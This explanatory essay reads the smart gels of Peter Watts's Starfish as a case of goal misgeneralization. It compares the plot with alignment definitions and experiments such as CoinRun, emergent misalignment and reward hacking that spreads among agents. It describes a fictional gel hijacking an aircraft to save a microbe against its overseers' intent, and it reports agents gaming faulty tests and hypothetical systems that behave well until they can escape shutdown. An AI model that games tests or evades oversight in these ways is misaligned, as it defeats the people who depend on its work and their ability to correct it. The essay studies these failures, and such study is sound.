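# The smart gels of Peter Watts's Starfish as a parable of goal misgeneralization

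## What the smart gels are and what they do in the novels

*Starfish* (1999) and its sequel *Maelstrom* (2001) are science fiction novels by the Canadian writer Peter Watts. Smart gels, which are central to the plot, are slabs of cultured brain cells that people train, rather than program, to run machines and make decisions. One gel learns to guard computer data and is then given a far larger job, defending the biosphere against a deep-sea microbe. It applies a lesson from the first job to the second, and as a result it favours the microbe. The error resembles what AI researchers now call goal misgeneralization, a term that came into use long after the books were published.

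Watts came to fiction from marine biology. He was born in Calgary in 1958, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Watts, Peter*. His curriculum vitae lists an honours degree in marine biology (1981) and a doctorate (1991) on how harbour seals haul out of the water. In the scientific references at the end of *Starfish*, he traces the gels to Masuo Aizawa, a Tokyo professor who had connected a few neurons to form the beginnings of logic gates.

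Most of the first book takes place at Beebe Station, three kilometres down on the Juan de Fuca Rift, a volcanic seam in the Pacific floor off Vancouver Island. A power utility, the Grid Authority, draws geothermal energy there. The station's crew are called "rifters". Surgeons have replaced one lung in each of them with machinery, and a tame virus has rewritten some of their enzymes to work under pressure. The Authority picks damaged people for the job, many with histories of abuse or violence, because its psychologist Yves Scanlon thinks they are "pre-adapted" to the place.

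Behemoth, which Watts spells βehemoth, lives in the hot vents near the station. Patricia Rowan, a senior executive of the Authority, describes it to Scanlon as more a competitor than a disease. It descends from a separate early form of life, uses a different genetic molecule, and takes up nutrients much faster than ordinary organisms. Cold and salt water confine it to the vents. On land it would slowly monopolise the nutrients that every food chain depends on, and everything from viruses to giant sequoias would die out.

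A second pest is the population of self-copying programs on the internet. They have evolved through parasitism and something like sex, and they wreck data and make ordinary e-mail unsafe. By the second book, people call the network Maelstrom and the programs wildlife.

### Brain cells on a slab

Joel Kita, a submersible pilot, gets an early look at a gel when technicians install one in the lifter, the airship that carries his craft out to sea. The gel, which comes in a flat box half a metre square, replaces his friend Ray Stericker. Stericker slides back the lid to show him a ridged, greyish layer in clear fluid, with rows of coated glass running through it as electrical contacts. The characters call this material head cheese. When Kita wonders how anyone programs such a thing, Stericker answers, "You don't. You teach it. Learns through positive reinforcement, like a bloody baby."

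The gels are used because they do some things better than silicon. The older autopilots in the story can recognise a tree, but they lose it when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees, so airlines and shippers kept human pilots for take-offs and landings. Gels are made of living neurons, which cope with changing scenery, so they fly lifters and steer "muckrakers", the huge robots that mine the seabed. They also guard the main junctions of the internet, where a news bulletin credits them with cutting infections by fifteen percent in six months. Each gel has grown its own wiring, so they share no standard design that a program could evolve to attack.

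The same private wiring makes a gel unreadable. Scanlon calls the gels black boxes that connect themselves up as they learn, and complains that "we don't know what kind of logic they use". Rowan thinks anyone who wants to know can simply ask. Scanlon replies that a gel may have learned only that certain sounds should follow certain other sounds, without any idea of what they mean. When Rowan objects that children learn to talk in the same way, Scanlon says they don't, because human brains have built-in speech centres and so share a starting point that a gel lacks.

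Watts later partly supports both of them. The gel that Scanlon questions can explain reinforcement well and spot a paradox, but it handles most incoming messages by matching them to arbitrary responses it has learned, and it has put off finding out whether these exchanges mean anything. Its spoken account of itself is accurate but omits the fact Rowan most needs, because nobody has thought to ask about it.

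### The gel that watched the clock

The chapter "Bulrushes" foreshadows the disaster on a small scale. Kita is taking a cell physiologist named Jarvis down to the rift. When Jarvis hears that a gel flies their lifter, he tells Kita about a gel that ran the London subway. It had a perfect record until one day a train let its passengers off at a station fifteen metres underground, the ventilators did not start, and the passengers suffocated.

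The gel had been switching on the fans by watching a digital clock on the wall, though everyone had assumed it was responding to something sensible, such as body heat, movement or carbon dioxide. Trains arrived at regular times, so certain patterns on the display coincided with arrivals, and the gel started the fans whenever one of those patterns appeared. Kita finishes the story by saying that vandals had smashed the clock.

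The story of the London gel is hearsay, even inside the novel. Jarvis is a biologist making conversation, and Kita, who half remembers the punchline, adds "or something". He also says that the story is ten years old and that engineers have since debugged the gels "from the molecules up". His evidence is that a gel has run his lifter for most of a year without a mistake. That should not reassure him much, because the London gel also made no mistakes while the clock worked, and no one could have told from a clean record under the usual conditions which cue it was using.

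### A disinterested judge

Rowan has kept Scanlon in quarantine for weeks when she tells him about the microbe Behemoth, and he wants to know who will decide whether he lives. She tells him that a smart gel will. The authorities had already burned a shipyard near Portland and a site further north to kill traces of the microbe. Larger measures would hit some countries harder than others, and the governments and corporations did not trust one another to order them. They chose a gel because they wanted a decision-maker without favourites or remorse.

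The consortium pulled one gel out of the internet at random, so that no member could accuse another of having preconditioned it. Every member then helped train it, and they authorised it to take the "necessary steps" on its own. The random draw guarded against a rival's tampering, but it also guaranteed them a gel already conditioned by a lifetime of work in the internet.

The gel's first act was to have a second gel installed on the rift to run simulations. Rowan took this "nepotism" for a good sign. The two gels are separate in the novel, though retellings tend to merge them. The first, Node 1211/BCC, has the authority and is in the network, while the second is on the seabed beside a nuclear weapon.

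The rifters find the second gel. Their altered brain chemistry lets them faintly sense nearby minds, and they notice something thinking inside a radioactive structure a few kilometres from the station. They can tell how hard it is thinking, but not what about. Brander, the crew member with a degree in systems ecology, averages two weeks of observations and gets a curve that repeats about every fifteen minutes, with five jumps in effort. He points out that an earthquake starting at the vent and travelling east would cross five faults at those intervals. The last is the Cascadia Subduction Zone, which has been locked for five hundred years and could wreck the coast if it slipped. Whenever the predicted damage on shore passes some threshold, the gel's simulation stops and begins again.

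Lubin, a rifter who knows more about weapons than he should, explains that the gel is predicting what would happen on the mainland if the bomb went off now, and will detonate it when the predicted outcome is acceptable. He reckons several charges must be buried around the vent, since a single one would need nearly three hundred megatons to clear a space half a kilometre wide.

The bomb is meant to sterilise the vent before Behemoth escapes. The earthquake is an unwanted side effect, and the gel's only task on the seabed is to find the moment when it will be smallest. Rowan's modellers gave even odds of detonating the bomb without breaking a window. Kirkus Reviews reverses this design when it says the weapon is set to trigger a devastating earthquake if Behemoth escapes.

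### Checkers or chess

Scanlon asks to speak to the gel in charge, and Rowan, out of guilt, lets him. The conversation goes badly at first. The gel tells him that it does not feel, that reinforcement matters most to it, and that it has no preferences. Its voice keeps shifting because it has assembled its speech from other people's. Scanlon suggests that it call behaviour that training has strengthened "good" and behaviour that dies out "bad". Then he asks how it would feel about a game of chess. It has never played and has to look the game up, but it says that chess would be good. It says the same of checkers, and Scanlon asks which would be better.

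"Checkers," it says, without hesitation.

Scanlon thanks it and ends the call. He has understood, but he tells nobody. He expects to die in quarantine, has come to side with the rifters against his employers, and thinks his silence may save the rifters for a while.

Watts then sets out Node 1211's reasoning from the inside. In its old job the gel learned to let files pass and to destroy the wildlife that attacked them. Over many cases it noticed that the strings worth keeping were simpler than the strings worth destroying, and it drew a general rule: "Simpler Is Better". The rule stops applying below some level of complexity, where there is no system left to prefer. Later the gel's inputs went dead and a different set arrived, presumably when the consortium unplugged it and set it up for its new duties. The gel remembers this as the Darkness.

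The new inputs describe two large self-sustaining systems, labeled "biosphere" and "βehemoth". The gel does not know what either word refers to, or whether it refers to anything. A third group of inputs lists the signals the gel can send. From these inputs, the gel infers that its answer should depend on comparing the two systems. It simulates them together and finds that they cannot coexist, and that Behemoth displaces the biosphere in about 71 percent of direct encounters. It also finds the biosphere bloated with redundancy and Behemoth lean, so the only rule it has kept from its earlier work clearly favors Behemoth.

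The one remaining obstacle is that the consortium has conditioned the gel to destroy the vents, and this conditioning will not fade. Node 1211 considers sparing them and rejects the idea. It looks for a way to obey its training and save Behemoth too, and finds that it can move a self-sustaining copy somewhere else before the bomb goes off.

The gel's earlier job taught it to tell files from wildlife. Complexity happened to separate the two, and the gel fixed on it without anyone's help. When Rowan later blames her technicians, they protest that "We never taught it that". Several common retellings get this wrong. TV Tropes, the fan-written wiki, says the job taught the gel to filter out complex programs. The reviewer in Ansible's *Peter Watts* found the flaw old-fashioned and likened it to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where a machine obeys a law whose crucial word nobody has defined. That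 comparison doesn't fit the chapter well, because the gel has no worded law to follow, only a sorting habit that its trainers did not know about.

The claim that the gels were trained on simple reward signals is right about the reward. Stericker speaks of positive reinforcement, and the gel tells Scanlon that reinforcement lowers the electrical resistance along a pathway, so that a weaker stimulus will produce the same behaviour next time. But neither describes the signal or what it measured, and a training programme in which every member of a quarrelling consortium took part does not sound simple. The word "simple" applies to the rule that the gel learned, and seems to have spread from there to accounts of the training.

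The claim that the gel wants to spread the microbe is harder to settle. The gel says that it lacks the receptors and chemicals that emotion requires, and so cannot prefer anything in the human sense. Its plan is also limited to rescuing one copy of Behemoth from the destruction it is bound to carry out. But it has run the simulations and knows that one system will displace the other. Watts closes the passage with the sentence "1211 knew exactly which side it was on." The passage clearly supports the claim that the gel sides with Behemoth, but it gives no evidence that the gel bears malice towards living things or even knows that they exist.

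### Who sets off the bomb

The rescue begins with two calls. An unfamiliar voice tells the rifters to expect evacuation in twelve hours and hangs up before they can ask why. An automated scheduler offers Kita eight and a half times his usual rate for a night run to the station. Most of the crew distrust the evacuation message and set off along the seabed towards land. Lenie Clarke, the central character, stays behind, and Kita brings up only her.

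On the way home, the gel flying the lifter announces that it will instead set Clarke down in open water fifteen kilometres from the coast. Kita cannot raise anyone by radio, so he traces the order to an internet address ending in BCC, for "biochemical cognition", which means that another gel sent it. Watts does not mention the number 1211 here, but the order matches the plan exactly, because Clarke has lived beside the vent for months and Behemoth does well inside a warm body.

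Rowan, meanwhile, has replayed Scanlon's interview in her head many times. She takes the recording to her systems staff, who are puzzled and then frightened. By the time they understand what "checkers" meant, satellites show a shuttle above the rift that, according to official records, is docked at Astoria. The staff refuse the blame, saying she gave them a job without telling them what was at stake or even what they were really doing.

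People set off the bomb. Within about an hour of the decision, an ordinary programmable computer sends the firing code, bypassing the gel at the weapon. Rowan wonders whether that gel protested that it was the wrong time or stood aside, and Watts does not say. The bomb goes off before the gel has found a safe moment, and the Cascadia fault gives way. Rowan thinks of it as a 9.5-magnitude earthquake striking ten million people, and a thirty-metre wave kills five million refugees who live along the shore. As she tells herself, the gel might have picked the same night anyway.

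The lifter survives the blast, but a missile then brings it down. Kita dies in the sinking submersible. Clarke, who can breathe water, starts swimming east.

In the prelude to *Maelstrom*, Rowan goes over all this with a man named Murphy, whose side of the conversation implies that the gels did not fire the weapon. That agrees with the first book, though many summaries say the gel fired it. Rowan concludes that gels that had learned to protect simple data from complex wildlife applied the same preference when they had to choose between a microbe and everything else. She knows about the hijacked aircraft. She also worries that the preference has spread to other gels, and the plan is to find and replace the affected ones.

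The first book gives her grounds for this. Node 1211 recalls that the gels in the network talked regularly, passing on news of infections and whatever else they had worked out. The lifter's gel changed course based on a message from another gel, with no human in between. The gels guarding the network had also all done the same sorting work, so some of them might have reached the same rule on their own.

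Replacing the gels does not stop Clarke, who travels ashore and across North America with Behemoth in her body in the later chapters of *Maelstrom*. Meanwhile, the net wildlife adopts her name and spreads it through the network.

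## Which alignment failure the story shows

Failures of trained systems differ in whether the trainers rewarded the right behaviour and whether the system still acts competently when its circumstances change. By these criteria, the main plot of *Starfish* is a case of goal misgeneralization, though an incomplete order contributed. The London subway disaster is a capability failure, meaning incompetence in a new situation.

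### Three definitions

The usual definition of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The trainers choose a reward, R, that expresses the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the environment later changes and the system earns little of R because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. This definition assumes that the system succeeded in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states explicitly that the reward is high in training and low afterwards.

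The change between training and use is a distribution shift. R′ is a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but not everywhere. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work after the shift, since otherwise the system tends to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not after the shift. Most real tasks meet both conditions. Whether a system then learns the proxy depends mainly on which goals its design and training method make easy to learn.

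In a capability failure, the system acts incompetently in the new situation and pursues no particular goal. Better general skills usually fix this, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures that normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. Better simulations, for example, would only have helped the gel rescue Behemoth more reliably.

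In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of a faulty objective but defeats its purpose. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute this failure to incorrect feedback, which gives the highest score to behaviour the designers do not want. They attribute goal misgeneralization to feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal. A quick test from Langosco and colleagues is the system's score on its training reward, which is high if the system exploits a bad reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized.

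Suppose trainers deduct a point from a gel for every corrupted file. The gel could keep a perfect score by deleting all its files, since deleted files can't be corrupted. The trainers would have to deduct points for lost files too. That change wouldn't fix Node 1211, because the novel gives no sign that anyone scored its file-guarding wrongly.

### A thousand cases

A correct reward can leave room for the wrong rule. In an invented example, a gel guarding a network meets 1,000 cases, each with data to protect and an attacker. The gel gains one point for defending the data and loses one for defending the attacker. In all 1,000 cases, the data happen to be simpler than the attacker.

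A gel scores 1,000 whether it follows the rule "defend what is assigned" or the rule "side with the simpler." The trainers can't tell from the scores which rule a gel has learned, and the reward doesn't favor either rule.

If the trainers add 10 cases in which the attacker is the simpler side, such as a short, crude worm attacking a large database, "defend what is assigned" scores 1,010 and "side with the simpler" scores 990. Training that strengthens whichever rule scores higher can now favor the right one. Ten cases do not guarantee that result, since a gel might learn "side with the simpler unless it is a worm" and also score 1,010. But the trainers can at least see that the plain version of the wrong rule loses points.

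Then the gel is assigned to defend the biosphere against Behemoth, which is simpler. The original 1,000 decisions never included a case where the attacker was the simpler side, so the two rules now disagree every time. Over 100 such decisions, the right rule would score 100 and the wrong one −100. A gel that chose at random would average zero, which is far better than a competent gel with the wrong rule would do. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence causes accidents, whereas a capable system can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

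The tie at 1,000 also rules out a poor search as the cause of the gel's failure in the example. In the prelude to *Maelstrom*, Murphy, a gel specialist, starts to explain the "glitch" to Rowan. He says his team used a particular algorithm "to get around local minima", and then she interrupts him. A local minimum is a solution better than all its near neighbours, where a search can get stuck even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the example, "side with the simpler" already has the highest possible score, so a better search could not have found a higher-scoring rule.

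### What nobody told Node 1211

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for an example of goal misgeneralization. The system must behave well in training and badly in a new setting. It must visibly keep its skills in the new setting. It must also perform some non-trivial task there nearly as well as possible, so that an observer can credit it with a goal.

Node 1211 guarded files well and then worked against the biosphere. It could still simulate two rival systems, find a way round its own conditioning and plan a rescue. One goal, getting a copy of Behemoth out of the vents, explains all of this, and by Rowan's estimate the hijacked lifter was two hours from success. For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have done the intended job with little extra training. That seems true here, since the gel needed only to run the same comparison and favour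 the other side.

There is still a good case for calling the disaster a specification failure. Watts says only that the consortium's training conditioned the gel to destroy the vents, which the gel intends to do. Nobody stated that the biosphere mattered, and even Rowan's technicians didn't know what was at stake.

On this reading the consortium made the mistake. It wanted Behemoth contained, but it trained the gel to destroy the place where Behemoth lives. Destroying that place contains Behemoth only if Behemoth stays there. Node 1211 found a case where Behemoth survives the destruction of the vents, so it would have fully carried out the only order it had. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified reward can produce a similar failure, when the designers choose a stand-in for their real aim that works in training and fails elsewhere.

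This reading explains how the gel could rescue Behemoth without disobeying, but not why it would try. A system games an order when the trick scores better than doing the task as intended, or scores as well for less effort. Under an order to destroy the vents, moving a copy of Behemoth adds nothing to the score, so the gel could have scored just as well with less effort by destroying the vents and leaving Behemoth to die. It did more because of what it learned in the file-guarding job, where the reward was right but the gel drew the wrong lesson from it.

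The distinction between incorrect and underspecified feedback supports the same verdict, because the vent order is underspecified rather than incorrect. Two of the gel's best-scoring options under the order are to sterilise the vents and stop there, or to remove a copy first and then sterilise them. The order does not favour the harmful option, and the gel chose between them using a rule from elsewhere.

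The formal definition measures training and use by the same reward, but the novel never gives a reward that covers both files and microbes. "Defend what is assigned" serves as that reward in the invented example, and it fits Rowan's account of what went wrong. But a reader could reasonably say that no such common goal existed, and that the consortium gave the gel a new job without saying what the job was for. That reader will put more of the blame on the specification.

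Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme that separates what designers wish for, what they build into the system, and what the system's behaviour reveals. In the novel, the consortium wished to save the biosphere but built in only an order about vents, which is a specification error. The gel's behaviour then revealed a preference for simple systems that was in neither the wish nor the order, which is goal misgeneralization. That preference caused the damage, because a gel with the same incomplete order but no such preference would have destroyed the vents and stopped.

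### The clock in the subway

The London gel passes part of the same test. Its record was perfect until the clock broke, so it had high reward in training and low reward after a shift. But it didn't competently pursue another goal, because it did nothing once the clock was broken.

The requirement of a non-trivial task rules out the reading that the gel was still perfectly pursuing a goal, "run the fans when those patterns appear". The patterns never appeared, so the gel met that goal by leaving the fans off, as any idle machine would.

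A better reason for the verdict comes from Langosco and colleagues, who say that in reinforcement learning, capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals correspond to the reward. The gel used the clock to tell when a train had arrived. When the clock broke, the gel lost track of the trains, but nothing in the anecdote suggests that it was working towards anything other than ventilated platforms. Node 1211 is the reverse case. Its forecast that Behemoth would displace the biosphere agrees with what Rowan's own experts feared, but it used the forecast to help the wrong side.

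The anecdote prepares the reader for the main plot, though the two failures differ. Both gels go wrong because something irrelevant coincided with the right answer throughout their training, but in London this distorted a gel's picture of the world, while in Node 1211 it distorted the choice of what to protect. The distinction is not always so clear. If the vandals had set the clock a few minutes fast, the gel would have ventilated an empty platform, and it would be harder to say whether it had misjudged when the trains came or had following the clock as its goal.

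### Gooey autopilots

Murphy thinks all such talk of goals is a mistake. He tells Rowan in *Maelstrom* that gels are "like big gooey autopilots". An autopilot can monitor altitude and weather and lower the landing gear at the right moment without being aware of any of them. Gels manipulate variables in the same way. They are not plotting to destroy the world, because they do not know it exists, and they are dangerous only if someone has connected an output to a bomb on a fault line.

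Much of this agrees with what Watts shows from inside Node 1211, which cannot tell whether the word "biosphere" refers to anything. But Shah and colleagues say that their definition of goal misgeneralization requires neither an inner representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Murphy's objection would be strong if the definition required a belief about the world or a desire to change it. They draw instead on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that one may credit a system with goals when doing so makes sense of its behaviour. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing that task well.

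This could make goals too cheap. A thermostat performs the task of keeping a room warm, and few people would worry about its ambitions. Langosco and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing two explanations of everything that a system did, a record they write as τ. One explanation treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward R. The other treats it as a device, d, that follows a fixed policy and pursues nothing. Each gets a probability:

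p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices

Here η is the weight that each reward or device has before anyone looks at the behaviour. If the reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device, the system has undergone goal misgeneralization. On a small grid, the calculation correctly distinguished a policy that headed for the goal's old position from one that got stuck. It quickly becomes unworkable for large systems, and its results depend on weights that are hard to choose, so for anything like a gel the test can only guide an informal judgement.

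That judgement is fairly easy to make about Node 1211. "It is getting Behemoth out" covers everything the gel does: comparing two systems, looking for a loophole in its conditioning and sending a lifter off course. It also predicts that the gel would look for another route if one of these steps failed. Describing the gel as a device that happens to take these steps would mean listing each one separately, and the list would give no basis for that prediction. The London gel is different, because describing it as a switch wired to a clock completely explains its behaviour.

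Node 1211 holds a rule, compares outcomes and searches for a plan, which is more than the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. Researchers use the term mesa-optimization when a trained system runs a search of its own, and the gel looks like an example. But Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both hold that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization.

Murphy's cleanup plan also relies on behaviour. He expects to find the affected gels "through simple interrogation", now that his people know what to look for. A question about checkers and chess would be enough to identify them, whether or not the gels had any idea what a game is.

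He rightly points out that Node 1211 could hijack an aircraft because it had command authority, which the other gels never had. Rowan can use this to decide whom to blame and what to disconnect, but it does not show that the gel had the right goal. An autopilot that has learned a bad rule can fly into a mountain even if it has no concept of a mountain.

His objection does count against reading the novel as a story about a scheming machine. Shah and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a system with an undesired goal knows that its overseers may shut it down, so it behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. Such a system would need to understand its own situation, which Node 1211 does not, and Node 1211 revealed its goal as soon as Scanlon asked the right question. The false record that placed Kita's shuttle at Astoria does look like concealment, but Watts never says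 who or what made the entry.

### Two kinds of simplicity

The word "simple" can cause confusion here because it also appears in a common explanation of goal misgeneralization. Node 1211 prefers simple things: files over wildlife, checkers over chess, Behemoth over the biosphere. Learning systems in general are said to prefer simple rules. When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learner needs a preference, or inductive bias, to settle on one. Langosco and colleagues expect that systems will often learn proxy goals because these are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they rely on simpler features.

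The second tendency might explain the first. A gel can measure a string's complexity by examining the string, but that may not show whether somebody wants the string protected. So a learner that favors easy rules could well learn "side with the simpler" instead of "defend what is assigned". Watts does not give this explanation. His gel just notices a regularity and generalizes from it. But he does call the rule "parsimony", which scientists normally use to mean preferring the simpler of two explanations, and this makes the two ideas easier to confuse.

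A preference for simple rules is independent of a preference for simple things. Suppose the files in the invented example had been large and intricate, and the attackers short and crude. A learner with the same preference for simple rules would have learned to "side with the more complex", which is just as short and easy to apply. Evidence that neural networks favour simple rules is therefore not evidence that they would favour microbes. Faced with Behemoth, this other gel would have defended the biosphere, and its trainers would have had no reason to suspect that it had learned the wrong rule.

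## How the story compares with experiments on trained systems

Since 2022, researchers have reproduced several steps of the story in real systems, though no experiment comes close to reproducing all of it. They have most directly confirmed that a system can learn a proxy goal without its trainers noticing.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization, using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but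 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, but "go right" earned as much as "get the coin", the same tie as in the invented example of 1,000 cases. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers also made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how well the game is going and guides the agent's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. So a single training run produced two different proxies, one in the agent and one in its critic.

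Putting the coin in random places in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further. But a few exceptions are not always enough to prevent it. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese scattered over larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. This makes the novel's story more plausible, because Watts never says that files were simpler than wildlife in every case Node 1211 met, and a network that size would surely have contained some bloated files and crude attackers.

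Another maze experiment is closer to the gel's situation. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, just as Node 1211's old job had not settled what to protect when neither side was a file.

### Searching for the rare case

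*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests how many exceptions a trainer needs in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and chests usually outnumber keys. The experiments varied the share of exceptions from one in 100,000 training levels to one in ten.

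Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. With this method, the mouse learned the proxy in the corner and key worlds unless about 10 percent of levels were exceptions. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The ten extra cases in the invented example make up about 1 percent, so on these figures they would have been enough only in the dish world.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average score but in practice stops a little short of it. If a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0 instead of 1 in one level in a thousand, its average falls by only 0.001, which training can easily leave uncorrected. The paper's first theorem makes this precise for scores between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of exceptions in training and ε the margin by which training may fall short of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the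 proxy perfectly after training and falls short of the best true score by more than βC, where β is the share of exceptions in use and C is a minimum loss on each. The theorem proves that this failure can happen but doesn't show that it will.

The proposed remedy replaces the average with regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score in a level and the score the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

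Here π is the policy, θ the level and V the expected score. Another program, the adversary, picks the levels where regret is greatest, and the policy is trained to minimize that maximum regret. The mouse that ignores the cheese now gets the awkward level every time, so its loss rises from 0.001 to 1.

The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the optimum on this measure also scores within ε of the best possible score in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The theorem assumes that a policy can tell which level it is in, so an ideal policy has no regret on any level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε against the worst mix of levels, and so against every other mix.

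Real adversaries are less thorough than the one in the theorem. The simpler one tested can only replay troublesome levels it has already encountered, so it does badly when these are very rare. A more flexible adversary also edits levels. It prevented the failure in all three worlds, at every non-zero share of exceptional levels, when a program calculated the best possible score exactly. Such a program is rarely available, so the best score so far is usually used instead. In the key world, where high scores on the exceptional levels were hard to reach by chance, this estimate was so misleading that the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

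An adversary of this kind might have shown Node 1211's first trainers a crude worm attacking a large database. It would not have shown them a biosphere, because the guarantee covers only situations that the trainers can generate and score correctly. The consortium could perhaps have generated the biosphere case, since the gel simulated the two systems from the data it was given, but someone would also have had to tell the gel which system should win.

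### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Node 1211 applies its rule to living things as well as data, whereas the CoinRun agent's mistake stays inside CoinRun. The closest measured parallel to Node 1211 is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly across a broad range of tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training an existing model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

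Training on subjects other than code can also have this effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 percent.

These results make the gel's broad preference more believable, but they are not cases of goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was incorrect. The researchers deliberately supplied bad examples, and the model learned to produce more of them, as the training demanded. The wider behaviour is also inconsistent, whereas Node 1211 applies its rule every time. On the longer set of questions, 94 percent of the answers were not misaligned, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven.

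A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests a deeper difference from the story. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that the model infers from the bad code what sort of author to imitate, then imitates that author on every subject. A rival explanation is that the internal changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

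*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before the extra training. Blocking the core of this pattern during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that hadn't had the extra training produced the misalignment. The model's generalization from code to dictators therefore depended on something it had learned earlier. Node 1211, by contrast, has no concept of a villain. Its rule is broad because the node can measure the complexity of any data it receives.

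Emergent misalignment can also begin without deliberately bad examples. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 finding from the AI company Anthropic. Models that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. This is closer to an ordinary training accident, but unlike the gel's error, it starts with specification gaming, because the training rewarded the cheating.

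The language-model work also casts doubt on Murphy's plan to find affected gels by questioning them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so its benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour separately. A question about checkers and chess would identify only the gels that had acquired this one preference.

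### A cheat in the shared record

In *Maelstrom*, Murphy calls the gels' preference a "meme" that has spread through the network. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether bad behaviour spreads among AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and allowed the agent to stop and report the fault instead. Vaid counted breaking that rule to pass the test as reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

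Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of this evidence comes from a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

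Reinforcement physically changes a gel's wiring, while Vaid's agents had fixed weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Seeing a cheat changed an agent's behavior only while the cheat, or the conversation containing it, was in its input. Vaid suggests that the accepted label served as permission and that the code supplied a method. On this reading, the agents picked up a trick and a reason to think it was allowed, but not a new goal.

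The effect also faded quickly. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

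Murphy predicts something similar in the novel. He expects the meme to die out within a week or two unless new input reinforces it, and he thinks Rowan's purge is a waste of effort. Vaid's results support his view over Rowan's as long as nobody retrains the agents. Vaid names as an open problem the case where an accepted cheat gets into the data used to train later models, which would be much closer to what Rowan fears.

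### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers have also trained cultured neurons, though for a far smaller job than any gel has. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew brain cells from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. Their system, DishBrain, connected the cells to a simple version of Pong. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

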